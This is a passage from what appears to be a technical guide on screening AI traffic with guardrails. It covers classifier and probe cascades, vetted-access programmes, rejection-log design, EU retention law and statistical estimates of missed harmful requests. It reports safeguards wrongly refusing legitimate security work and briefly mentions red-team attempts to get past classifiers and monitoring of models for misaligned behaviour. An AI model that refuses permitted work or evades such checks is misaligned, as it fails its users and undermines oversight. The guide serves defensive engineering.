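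Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the first published system's rate of 0.38%. In the table, the older design refused 0.073%, so the reduction is about a third, and the cascade without a probe had a lower refusal rate than the final system. The probe's clear advantage is that it uses less computing. Anthropic estimates the added computing at roughly 1%, but for traffic to a different model, Claude Opus 4.0.

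The evidence on robustness comes from very few events. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final system, over some 1,700 hours, and found one serious weakness. At the rate measured for the cascade of two classifiers, they would have found one or two, so the difference could easily be chance. A test on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts is better evidence for the probe. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and their scores were less closely correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers. The probe reads activations and the classifier reads text, which is the kind of difference between stages that *Agentic Security* recommends.

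All the paper's authors work at Anthropic. Outside groups, including the UK's AI Security Institute, tested versions of the system, but the refusal and cost figures are Anthropic's own. The figures also apply to a narrow policy, covering topics such as nerve agents that few people ask a chatbot about. A shop that screens for abuse and card numbers should expect far more than 0.05% of its messages to trigger a check.

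*Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, still cited these figures in November 2026. It also described OpenAI's cascade against biological misuse, which covers all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models. A fast classifier flags content on the topic, and a reasoning model then decides whether the user may see the response. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring of all external tool use for misaligned behaviour by the model itself, and acknowledged that the computing cost was significant.

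### Google's probes for Gemini

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested against computer attacks uses a probe with two thresholds. It passes requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model for a decision.

The best cascade setting sent 8% of test requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade does about as well as Flash for much less money.

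The weighted error reflects how rare attacks are. Kramár and colleagues counted a wrong flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a wrong flag on a legitimate security question. The people most likely to suffer from these choices are those who do security work:

| | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
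| Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Legitimate conversations about security wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that develop over a conversation missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

An engineer who asked 50 such security questions a day would get about three wrong flags from the probe alone, or seven from Flash alone. The questions superficially resemble attacks, so a normal working day would probably produce fewer wrong flags. The conversation figures are also rough. Every wrong-flag rate in that test is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests that the test used only 61 conversations.

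The simplest probe, which averages the scores of all tokens, missed 99% of the attacks inside very long prompts. The selected probe, which takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, missed 3%. Training another probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

This work informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini for its users. But the error rates come from Google's own test collections, so they don't measure how often Gemini wrongly refuses a real user.

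### Uber's guardrail for customer-facing agents

Anthropic and Google screen for rare and severe misuse. A shop is more likely to want its assistant to stick to orders and refunds, so its guardrail has to judge whether each message is on topic.

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks each request before the agent starts work and each answer before the user sees it. A language model does the checking, using an allowlist that describes what the agent is for and sometimes a blocklist of forbidden requests. It outputs a single token, for "allow" or "block".

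The researchers tested several versions of the guardrail on 2,000 messages, mostly synthetic, to and from assistants for office work, team chat, banking and travel. A guardrail that made no errors would have blocked 996 of them.

| What the guardrail received | Recall | False-positive rate | Off-topic messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 75.0% | 3.7% | 57.3% |
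| A blocklist only | 51.0% | 8.7% | 14.5% |
| A first allowlist | 90.1% | 3.7% | 83.3% |
| A refined allowlist | 95.3% | 3.6% | 93.5% |
| An allowlist and a blocklist | 98.0% | 8.2% | 96.8% |

Compared with the general description, the two lists together raised recall from 75.0% to 98.0% and the false-positive rate from 3.7% to 8.2%. The refined allowlist alone achieved most of the gain in recall without increasing false positives. Adding the blocklist caught 27 more bad messages but also blocked 46 more good ones.

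Half the test messages were out of bounds, a far larger share than in most live traffic. If 100 of the shop's 10,000 messages were out of bounds, the blocklist would catch about 3 more of them and wrongly block about 455 more good ones.

The researchers refined the allowlist by studying the guardrail's mistakes on this same collection, which could have inflated the measured accuracy. They therefore repeated the process, refining the allowlist on one part of the collection and testing the guardrail on another. Accuracy was still about 96%.

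Speed restricted which model Uber could use. The company wanted nine out of ten checks to finish within 100 milliseconds, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had to call over the network, could not consistently meet this target. Uber also rejected an open model that typically took 150 milliseconds. In the selection tests, that model wrongly approved 7% of adversarial requests, compared with 15% for the faster model Uber chose. The fastest model would have blocked between a third and a half of legitimate requests.

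In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 85.7% had fewer than 1,000 tokens. The system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the guardrail model, to avoid slowing the other checks. This affects 2.1% of traffic, or 21,000 requests on the million-request day.

Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate requests and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should block. If the application blocks over-long prompts, the length limit may therefore block more legitimate requests than the model's mistakes do. If it lets them through, coverage is at most 97.9%.

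Uber estimated its guardrail's production error rates by having a stronger language model label a sample of traffic without seeing the guardrail's decisions. Reviewers then settled the cases where the two disagreed, and some where they agreed. This method is sensible because both models could make the same mistake. But Uber measured its own system, and it reports the results only as round limits, without the sample size.

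### The case for screening selectively

The best argument against screening every request is that harmless users bear almost all of the burden. On the million-request day, 999 of every 1,000 requests checked are harmless.

One drawback of screening every request is delay. Two 100-millisecond checks add 200 milliseconds to each exchange, which a customer will hardly notice. But an agent that makes 50 tool calls, with a 100-millisecond check before each, takes five seconds longer.

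The cost also matters more to some companies than to others. Anthropic's 1% overhead depends on a probe, which a company that rents its model can't install. That company has to pay for a separate guardrail, and the right one depends on the route. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares guardrails on detection, false positives, delay and cost, found that small specialised classifiers matched general language models at ordinary content moderation and were much faster. On requests deliberately altered to avoid detection, only general models combined high detection with an acceptable false-positive rate, though specialised detectors did better on prompt injection. *BELLS-O* concludes that busy chat services, fast agents and overnight batch jobs each need a different guardrail.

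Blocked work is the most serious harm because it falls repeatedly on the same people, so a few could be unable to do their jobs even when the average refusal rate is 0.05%. In April 2026 PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic's safeguards were stopping security researchers in the middle of legitimate projects. Tim Becker tried to resume several sessions and got the same error each time. Once the system had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, so researchers had to start again. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem was, but they are consistent with Google's tests, where legitimate security questions had by far the highest rates of wrong flags.

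These are good reasons to choose a cheaper check or a different response to a flag, but weaker reasons to have no check. Nobody is waiting for the shop's nightly summaries, so delay doesn't justify leaving the batch job unscreened. At the prices above, a small model could screen a million requests for $17. If wrong refusals are the problem, the guardrail can flag a message for review and let it through, although any card number in the message would still reach the model provider. A job that sends a model only kettle dimensions can still reasonably be exempt from screening.

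### Looser rules for vetted users

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to solve the security researchers' problem by changing the rules for people they have vetted. OpenAI introduced its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* later reported plans to extend it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

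By late November 2026, OpenAI was offering this access through a product called Daybreak, which had two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a company's own systems and other advanced testing. Both tiers reduce refusals, but the newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. Normally, only organisations can get Red.

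Approval takes effect only after an administrator enables the access for particular people or projects, and the access must also be on for the individual request. OpenAI forbids its use for customer-facing traffic, so a security company can't put the less restricted model behind its public chatbot. Other safeguards still apply, and even Red users may get a safety message.

OpenAI also requires security measures that make accounts harder to steal, and it holds customers responsible for misuse. An individual can lose approval for turning off the advanced security settings or not having a qualifying hardware key, a physical device for logging in. Under OpenAI's contract terms, customers other than some government bodies must cover the company's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the rules, and the usual limits on a customer's liability do not apply.

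Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, for defence, red-team testing and specialised work. Anthropic states that its Usage Policy applies in full at every tier. Applicants verify their identity, describe their work and attest to their security controls. By default, Anthropic blocks some work that has legitimate defensive uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability to test it, but vetted users can apply to do it. Users cannot unblock ransomware development or mass data theft through the ordinary application process.

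In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security researcher Helton describes going through this process. Anthropic blocked one of his requests, then approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied. It told him that he still could not write ransomware, but he considered this restriction closer to a suggestion than a hard control. A looser policy needs testing too, because the remaining checks may be weaker than the terms imply.

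In both programmes, vetted users get a different policy, and their requests still go through safeguards. The shop's fraud team pastes scam messages into a model all day and keeps triggering the filter. The shop could give the team an API key that bypasses the guardrail, or it could do as the programmes do and keep the team on the screened route, with a policy that allows scam messages but still masks card numbers.

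A direct key and a separate policy would both end the wrong refusals. But the direct key would bypass screening, so customers' card numbers would reach the model provider. The separate policy would keep screening coverage the same and let the shop tighten the rules for one person without cutting off the whole team.

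## What a rejection record contains and how long it is kept

If the shop gives its fraud team a separate policy, the logs have to record which policy applied to each message. Otherwise a reviewer who finds that a scam message reached the model can't tell whether the detector missed it or the fraud team's policy allowed it.

A rejection record is the log entry a system writes when a guardrail blocks a request or an answer. Its fields limit what anyone can find out later, because nobody can recover a threshold or policy version that the system did not save.

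### The fields of one record

Suppose a customer types "What do you sell that will kill bindweed?" into the chat window, and a classifier for violent language blocks the message. An invented record of this might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | r-58213 | Which other log entries concern the same request? |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Did the block coincide with an outage or a new release? |
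| Route | Website chat, streamed | How did the request travel to the model? |
| Application | Support assistant, version 3.2 | Which program sent it, and who can fix that program? |
| Caller | c-9041 | Has the guardrail blocked the same person before? |
| Stage | Input | Did the check cover a message, a retrieved passage, a tool call or a reply? |
| Guardrail | Violence classifier, version 2.1 | Which detector gave the verdict? |
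| Policy | Customer policy, version 14 | Which rules applied? |
| Category | Violence | What kind of violation did the detector find? |
| Score and threshold | 0.83, threshold 0.80 | How close was the decision? |
| Verdict | Block | What did the policy require? |
| Action | Refused before the model call | What did the system do? |
| Check status | Completed | Did the check run to the end? |
| Content pointer | Text store, item 77120, expires 12 December | Where can an authorised reviewer read the message? |

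The versions and the threshold matter most when a customer complains later. If the shop raises the threshold to 0.85 the following week, a reviewer who resends the bindweed question will see it go through and may conclude that the customer was mistaken. The record shows that the question was blocked because its score exceeded the old threshold by 0.03. A score of 0.99 would suggest a fault in the classifier that a small change to the threshold cannot fix. Fixed rules have no score, so their records need to identify the rule that fired. In llmshieldr, a guardrail package for R, every finding has a rule identifier and a severity.

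The caller field contains a pseudonym, a code that replaces the customer's name or account number. The code lets the shop distinguish one customer who triggered 40 blocks from 40 customers who triggered one each. The list that links codes to accounts should be stored separately, with stronger protection.

The verdict and the action need separate fields because they can differ, as in audit mode. The action field should also show whether the model call had already started, because a check that runs alongside the model can return "block" after the provider has received the prompt.

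A rejection record should also identify any retrieved passage that triggered a finding. According to llmshieldr's *Getting Started*, the package's audit log gives the row number and source of each such passage. If planted text in an old complaint caused a block on the kettle request, a reviewer could use these fields to find the complaint instead of studying the customer's message.

### Records of checks that blocked nothing

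A log that contains only rejections can mislead even when every entry is correct. Suppose the shop's log shows 90 blocked chat messages on Monday and 45 on Tuesday. The number may have dropped because customers were more polite, because the classifier timed out on half of Tuesday's messages and let them through, or because somebody raised the threshold.

Records of every check would show which explanation is right. If they show 9,000 completed checks on Monday, and 4,500 completed checks and 4,500 timeouts on Tuesday, the classifier blocked 1% of the messages it checked on both days. The number of blocked messages fell only because half of Tuesday's checks timed out, which left those messages unscreened.

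Altered requests need records for a different reason, which is to help trace problems that the alterations cause. If the personal-data check masks the phone number in the kettle message, the assistant's note to staff will contain a placeholder instead of the number, and nobody will ring the customer. The chat program's log will show a normal exchange, but a record of the masking would show why nobody rang.

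Failed checks and checks that never came due each need their own status, as in Zhang and colleagues' three outcomes. A skipped check is harder to record, because the program that should have written the entry never ran. The application can solve this by saving a list of the required checks under the request identifier before it starts work. Each night, another program can compare these lists with the verdicts and report any request with a missing verdict. This will not find calls that a forgotten script makes with a developer's old key, because the script saves no list to compare. Finding those calls requires an outside count, such as the provider's bill.

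Recording every check takes little storage. PromptShield's *Audit Logging* describes a screening tool that writes one line for every request, whatever the outcome. Its sample line has about 400 characters. At a million requests a day, six months of logs would take up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping the full text of the prompts and answers would usually take much more space and is far riskier.

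### What products write to their logs

PromptShield's log line gives the time, the model, the number of tokens, the delay and whether the tool allowed, masked or blocked the request. In the sample, the tool masked an email address in the prompt, and the field `response_scanned` is false, which means the tool did not screen the answer. A team could use that field to calculate the share of answers it screens. But the sample has no policy version, score, threshold or application name. If the shop changed its policy at noon, this line alone would not show which version applied.

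PromptShield states that the log contains no personal data, because each line gives only the type of data found, such as "email address". However, the sample line includes the caller's IP address, which EU law can treat as personal data because it may help identify someone, so the shop would have to protect this log too.

Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests* describes a platform for running software agents that divides the information between a trace and an audit log. The trace records a single request and, according to Redpanda, covers every step across agents, tools, models and services. The audit log records who did what and whether the platform allowed it.

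When Redpanda's own gateway runs a guardrail, the result appears in both the audit log and the traces. The audit log gives the outcome as "Denied" or "Masked" and names the guardrail. But if the model is on Amazon Bedrock, Bedrock runs the guardrail itself, and Redpanda's audit log doesn't link a blocked call to a guardrail. A count of guardrail blocks based only on the audit log would therefore miss all those for Bedrock models, which are recorded in the traces.

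The same event can also look different in the caller's log. When a guardrail blocks an agent's request, the agent normally gets an error with the code `guardrail_intervened` and logs a failure. A person using a chat program gets the refusal as an ordinary reply, so the program records a success. Even an agent gets an ordinary reply if the guardrail intervenes after the answer has started streaming. The shop should therefore count blocks from the guardrail's records, not from application errors.

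For models outside Bedrock, Redpanda rejects the request with the message "guardrail evaluation failed" if it cannot complete a check. These cases belong with the failed checks, because a team that counted them as ordinary rejections might mistake an expired password for a wave of abuse.

According to Redpanda's *Review the Audit Log*, the audit log also covers management actions such as configuration changes. These entries can explain why rejections suddenly stop, because a disabled guardrail keeps its settings but skips its checks. If rejections stop at noon, the reviewer can look for a configuration change just before then.

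### Whether to keep the text

The bindweed record looks like a correct block because the category is violence, the score is above the threshold and the check completed. Only the message text shows that the customer was asking about weeds. Reviewers also need the text of some allowed messages, ideally a random sample, to find ones that should have been blocked.

But rejected messages are unusually sensitive. A personal-data check selects the messages that contain card numbers, so a log of their full text gathers those numbers in one place. A self-harm check likewise selects messages from people in distress. The shop could stop a card number from reaching the model provider and then leak it from its own log.

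Logs can leak without anyone getting past a guardrail or manipulating a model. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and users' chat histories. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it.

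A company can reduce the danger in several ways, each of which takes something away from reviewers.

| What the shop keeps | What reviewers can do with it | What a leak exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Full text for a year | Judge any verdict from that year and test new guardrails | Up to a year of messages |
| Redacted text | Judge most verdicts on abuse, but few on personal data | Whatever the detector missed |
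| Hashes only | Find exact repeats | Little from ordinary sentences, but often card and phone numbers |
| Full text for 30 days, with restricted access | Judge recent verdicts | Up to 30 days of messages |

Redaction replaces each item of personal data with a label. If the same detector does both the screening and the redacting, its mistakes affect the log too. Suppose 200 messages a month contain card numbers and the detector catches 180 of them. If the shop stores the redacted text of all its messages, the card numbers in the other 20 remain in a log that staff believe is clean. If the detector mistakes an order number for a card number, the reviewer sees only the label "card number" and can't tell that the detector was wrong.

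A hash, a short code computed from a text, lets the shop recognise an exact repeat without storing the message. It doesn't help anyone judge whether a verdict was right, and it changes completely if the customer adds a comma. It also protects short numbers poorly. A card number often has 16 digits. A thief who knows the first six, which identify the bank, and calculates the last, which is a check digit, has nine left to guess. A computer can hash all billion possibilities within minutes and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret. The caller's pseudonym needs a secret key too, because anyone with a list of customers' email addresses could otherwise hash them and compare.

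For most companies, short retention with restricted access is probably the best of these choices. The shop would store the message text separately and delete it after 30 days unless a reviewer needs it for an open case, and it would keep the rest of each record for longer. A leak could then expose about one-twelfth as many messages as it would if the shop kept the text for a year. A customer who complains on day 40 about a block that nobody reviewed will get a less satisfactory answer, because the text will have been deleted.

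Access rules matter because the store holds the full text until it is deleted. llmshieldr's *Threat Model* recommends writing audit logs to storage meant for sensitive data. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* advises companies to record inputs and outputs and to define who can access the logs and under what conditions. The deletion date also has to cover every copy, because deleting a message from the text store achieves little if it remains in the trace, a backup or an error report.

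### Two EU laws on keeping logs

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the shop if it sells to people in the EU. It limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose, which lawyers call minimisation. It also forbids a company from keeping the data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires, but it doesn't set a number of days. The GDPR still applies if the shop replaces names with codes, because the shop can link each code to a customer.

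The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, has the opposite effect. Three of its articles concern logs for systems it classifies as high-risk. Here, the "provider" is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organisation that uses it.

- **Article 12:** According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The events have to be relevant for spotting risks and substantial changes, for the provider's monitoring after sale, and for the deployer's monitoring in use.
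- **Article 19:** The provider must keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, as activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets out.
- **Article 26:** The deployer has the same six-month minimum for the logs under its own control, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The two laws conflict less than they appear to. Articles 19 and 26 make an exception where other law, specifically including data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 12 sets the purposes of logging but, for most systems, does not list the fields a log must contain. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where the log must include the input data that led to a match.

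A plausible reading is that a company can keep short records for six months or more and delete the full text of prompts earlier, if the three purposes do not require the text. But if a system automatically logs whole prompts, the six-month minimum may cover them too, so it is better to decide what the log contains before the system starts writing it. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor rather than a regulator, interprets the requirements similarly. It recommends logging only what the three purposes need, using pseudonyms where possible and keeping an explicit list of fields.

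Flux Point Studios also takes "lifetime" to mean the time until the system's owner retires it. On this reading, a company that changes its logging supplier has to keep recording throughout the change.

A deployer may hold the logs from its own gateway, while the provider holds those from the system's servers. Article 13 of the AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A deployer should still check before buying that it can export the logs.

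A written policy may not be enough to show that a company meets these duties. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies. However, they often lack proof that the policies cover their particular AI systems and that somebody knows how to retrieve the logs. A simple test is to pick a request from five months ago and ask a colleague to find its records.

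### When the logging duties apply, and to whom

None of these logging duties applied in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged.

The duties now start on 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses in the Act's Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI that counts as high-risk because of EU product safety law, such as some AI in medical devices.

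The shop's assistant would almost certainly fall outside them, because answering questions about kettles and issuing refunds are not high-risk uses. If the shop used the same model to rank job applicants, that system would probably be high-risk, even with the same guardrail. Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has published draft guidelines on this classification, which may help with borderline cases.

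Some systems in sensitive fields also escape the duties, at least at first:

- An Annex III system may not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider has to document that assessment before selling the system.
- A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If it is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
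- The Act's logging articles no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Union instead requires the Commission to write matching requirements, including Article 19's log-keeping, into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Some companies outside the high-risk categories will have another reason to keep rejection records. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and also systems that can foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification if they lack reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct known misuse. The European Union lists prompt guardrails and methods for following and reporting misuse as examples of safeguards. It does not require a rejection log, but the maker of an image generator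 would find it hard to show that it corrects misuse if it kept no record of that misuse.

The shop has no six-month minimum to meet, so it can choose its own retention periods within data-protection law, as long as it can justify them. It might reasonably keep the text for thirty days if most complaints arrive within a month, and the rest of each record for a year if it compares one Christmas with the next.

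## How rejection records are aggregated and what the totals show

Suppose the shop has grown, and in one month its web app makes 800,000 requests and its batch jobs make 200,000. The guardrail log contains 4,000 rejections, or 0.4% of the million requests. A manager who sees about 0.4% every month would probably think all was well. Dividing the figures by route reveals a possible problem:

| Route | Requests | Rejections | Rejection rate |
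|---|---|---|---|
| Web app | 800,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Batch jobs | 200,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Both | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |

The batch route would show about 1,000 rejections at the web app's rate. The gap is too large to be chance, so either the batch jobs send much cleaner text than customers do, or their requests aren't being screened. The totals would be the same in both cases, so the shop has to use the individual records to tell which is true.

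### Collecting records in one format

Each route tends to have its own log, and the same event can look different in each. For example, under a policy to mask phone numbers in prompts, Redpanda's platform sends the masked prompt to the model if the provider is Amazon Bedrock, but blocks the request for other providers. If 100 customers on each route typed their phone numbers, the Bedrock log would contain 100 masked requests and the other log would contain 100 rejections.

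No finished standard exists for such a format. The nearest candidate comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that defines how programs record their activity. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* still has the status "Development". Under these conventions, existing software should not switch to a newer version by default, so two of the shop's programs could use different field names for a long time. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). The shop should store the format's version with each record.

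Some products also omit the records needed to calculate a rate. LLM Gateway's *Security Events* describes a dashboard with total violations, violations in the past day, and the numbers blocked and redacted. The dashboard lists the rule and category for each violation, but not the route or caller, and it has no count of requests checked. The shop would see 4,000 violations there and nothing about the batch jobs. NeuralTrust, by contrast, documents a gateway that records an event for every request it receives, including the route and the final action.

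Cisco's *AI Guardrails Logs* describes logs that exist only if the customer has attached a guardrail profile to its policy. A route without a profile therefore has an empty log, just like a route where nothing went wrong. The logs also cover only the past 24 hours, so a monthly total requires a daily export.

Copying everything to one place can also spread secrets. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a fault in a widely used gateway, which could log a caller's API key in plain text if a customer's own guardrail returned the whole request as its result. The key could then reach billing logs and traces, where more people could read it. A collector that copies only a fixed list of fields would not have copied the key.

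### Matching verdicts to model calls

The shop can now compare the provider's list of model calls with its own list of verdicts. For each call, a program looks for a verdict with the same request identifier.

According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the NeMo Guardrails toolkit produces a tree of records for each request, with a branch for each check that ran. In the newer of the toolkit's two engines, the call to the main model has its own branch, and any model call that a check makes is recorded under that check. This distinction matters because a provider's bill counts both kinds of call. If the shop's web guardrail is a model from the same provider, the bill for the million requests could show about 1.8 million calls. A separate API key for the guardrail would separate the two counts.

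When the check and the model run in parallel, the same engine records whether the check or the model's answer finished first. Reviewers can use this record to find prompts that the model had fully processed before the check blocked them.

For the batch route, the comparison could have several results:

| Verdicts found for the 200,000 batch calls | Likely explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
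| 200,000 completed, all "allow" | The check ran, and the text is clean or the detector cannot recognise the harm in it | Send a test message and review a sample |
| None | The route is unscreened, or its verdicts are not reaching the log | Inspect the route's configuration |
| 120,000 completed, 80,000 timed out | The check reached only part of the traffic, so coverage is 60% | Raise the guardrail's capacity and rerun the failed checks |
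| 200,000 completed, some "block", but no blocked requests | The guardrail is in audit mode | Decide whether to start blocking |

A missing verdict is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that a request bypassed the checks. NVIDIA's newer engine, for example, runs the checks but discards every record without a warning if the developer has not set up a component to receive them.

To find the cause, Redpanda suggests checking whether the guardrail and the particular policy are on, whether the provider's configuration refers to the guardrail, and whether the policy applies in the right direction, since a policy for outputs never acts on a prompt. Finally, it suggests checking whether the request went through the platform.

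A guardrail that reads only the opening of each email might still log 200,000 "allow" verdicts. The shop could add an email with an invented card number to each night's batch and set an alarm for any night when the guardrail fails to reject it. If the guardrail rejects the test email and a sample of the real ones contains nothing harmful, it probably rejected no real emails because none were harmful.

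Confirming that every request was screened requires matching individual records, because the totals can agree even when one route is unscreened. Suppose the web route receives 800,000 requests and the batch route, which has no guardrail, receives 200,000. If a fault makes the web guardrail check a quarter of its requests twice, it produces 1,000,000 verdicts, which equals the number of requests on both routes combined.

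### Merging retries

A program that receives an error often sends the same request again. If it sends the request five times, one blocked message produces five rejection records. This is most likely with agents, because some platforms report a block to an agent as an error.

The shop could merge records that share a caller, application and text hash and fall within ten minutes of one another, counting them as one incident and storing the number of attempts. If it merges rejections, it also has to merge repeated requests, or the rejection rate will be too low. It would still need the unmerged records to calculate coverage, because every attempt that reaches the model is a separate call.

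When repeated attempts at the same prompt are merged into one record, the record should include every verdict. Zhang and colleagues found in their batching experiments that two copies of a prompt sometimes got different decisions. If four attempts are blocked and the fifth succeeds, the customer got an answer, so a record marked only "blocked" would be wrong.

Rewording a blocked message is not retrying in this sense. The gardener may explain that bindweed is a plant, while someone else may be looking for a phrasing that the guardrail accepts. A reviewer needs to read the attempts to tell these people apart, so the shop should keep each attempt as a separate record and link the records by conversation.

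### Grouping the records and setting alerts

After merging retries, the shop can count incidents by route, caller, category and policy version. Each count needs its own denominator, because forty rejections from the fraud team are a lot out of 200 requests but very few out of 200,000.

The web app's 4,000 rejections average about 133 a day. If rejections were independent events, the daily number would typically vary by about $\sqrt{133} \approx 11.5$, and more than 168 would occur by chance less than once in 300 days, so 168 could serve as a first alert threshold. Real rejections aren't independent, because Saturdays are busy and one angry customer can cause twenty, so a threshold based on the same weekday in previous weeks would work better. If the shop sets alerts for 100 different groups and each goes off by chance once in 300 days, there will be a false alarm about every three days.

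The shop also needs an alert for too few rejections. If a route has $n$ requests and the usual rejection rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no rejections at all is roughly

$$e^{-np}$$

At a rejection rate of 0.5%, a tool with 200 requests a day would have no rejections on 37% of days, so an alert after one day without rejections would go off too often to be useful. With 1,000 requests a day, the chance of a day without rejections falls to 0.7%. An alert for missing verdicts doesn't need this calculation and can go off after the first few missing verdicts.

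### Why a rising count is ambiguous

Suppose the web app has 6,000 rejections the next month, again out of 800,000 requests. The rate has risen from 0.5% to 0.75%, so heavier traffic is not the reason. Several other explanations remain:

| Cause | What the breakdown would show |
|---|---|
| A stricter policy | The rise starts with the new policy version, and the new version blocks more of the same old messages |
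| One persistent caller | A single account has most of the extra rejections, and the number of people with at least one rejection has hardly changed |
| A new user group | New accounts, or one language or application, have the extra rejections, and established users' rate is unchanged |
| More abuse | The rate rises among many established callers under the same policy version, and reviewers find that as large a share of the blocks is correct as before |

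A rise in rejections may have two causes at once. The shop might introduce a stricter policy on the day its Christmas advertising brings in thousands of new customers. To separate the two causes, it can run 10,000 stored messages from the month before through both versions of the policy. If the old version blocks 50 and the new one 75, the policy alone accounts for the increase. If both block 50, the rise comes from a change in the customers or their messages.

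The same ambiguity affects published statistics. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, and they conclude that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work. To support this, they cite a shift towards requests for help inside networks that the attackers had already entered.

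The study also acknowledges that better detection may have contributed. It includes only accounts that Anthropic noticed, banned and knew enough about to classify, so a change in what Anthropic detects, bans or knows about accounts could shift the percentages even if attackers behaved as before. The risk score draws partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers, which may have changed during the year. Scoring both halves of the year with one unchanged classifier would remove that problem, but not the effect of how accounts were selected.

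### Estimating misses from a sample

Rejection records contain no misses, so the shop has to estimate their number from a random sample of allowed requests.

Of the million requests, 996,000 went through. We assume for now that the batch route was screened, so any harmful request that went through is a miss. Reviewers read 10,000 of the 996,000, chosen at random, and find 3 harmful ones, or 0.03%. That rate suggests about 300 misses in total.

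Three is a small number, and another sample might easily have contained one or seven. The exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, which solve

$$P(X \ge 3 \mid p_L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le 3 \mid p_U) = 0.025$$

where $X$ is the number of harmful items in a sample of 10,000. So $p_L$ is the rate at which finding three or more would be just barely plausible, and $p_U$ is the rate at which finding three or fewer would be. The solutions are about 0.006% and 0.088%, which correspond to roughly 60 and 870 misses.

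If reviewers also judge that 3,000 of the 4,000 rejections were correct, the guardrail caught 3,000 harmful requests and missed about 300. Its recall would be 91%, but given the interval for the misses, it could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%. If reviewers read four times as many messages and found 12 harmful ones, the range of misses would narrow to about 150–520. If they found none in the original 10,000, the guardrail could still have missed up to about 370 harmful requests.

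Reviewers' mistakes can also make the estimate far too high. If they wrongly call one harmless message in a thousand harmful, they will report about ten false misses in 10,000 messages, more than three times the number of real ones. A second person should therefore read every message that the first marks as harmful. This won't catch harmful messages that the first reader overlooked, but planting a few known harmful messages in the sample would show how often that happens.

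Reviewers find more misses per hour when they read only the messages that scored just below the threshold. But this sample cannot be scaled up to all traffic, and it omits misses that scored far below the threshold. The shop could sample messages near the threshold and those further below it at different rates, as long as it estimates the misses in each group separately and then adds the results.

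If the batch route was unscreened, its harmful messages are bypasses, and the shop should sample that route separately. A simple random sample of 10,000 requests would include only about 2,000 batch requests. If all three harmful messages came from those, the harmful-message rate on that route would be about 0.15%.

### Finding patterns across conversations

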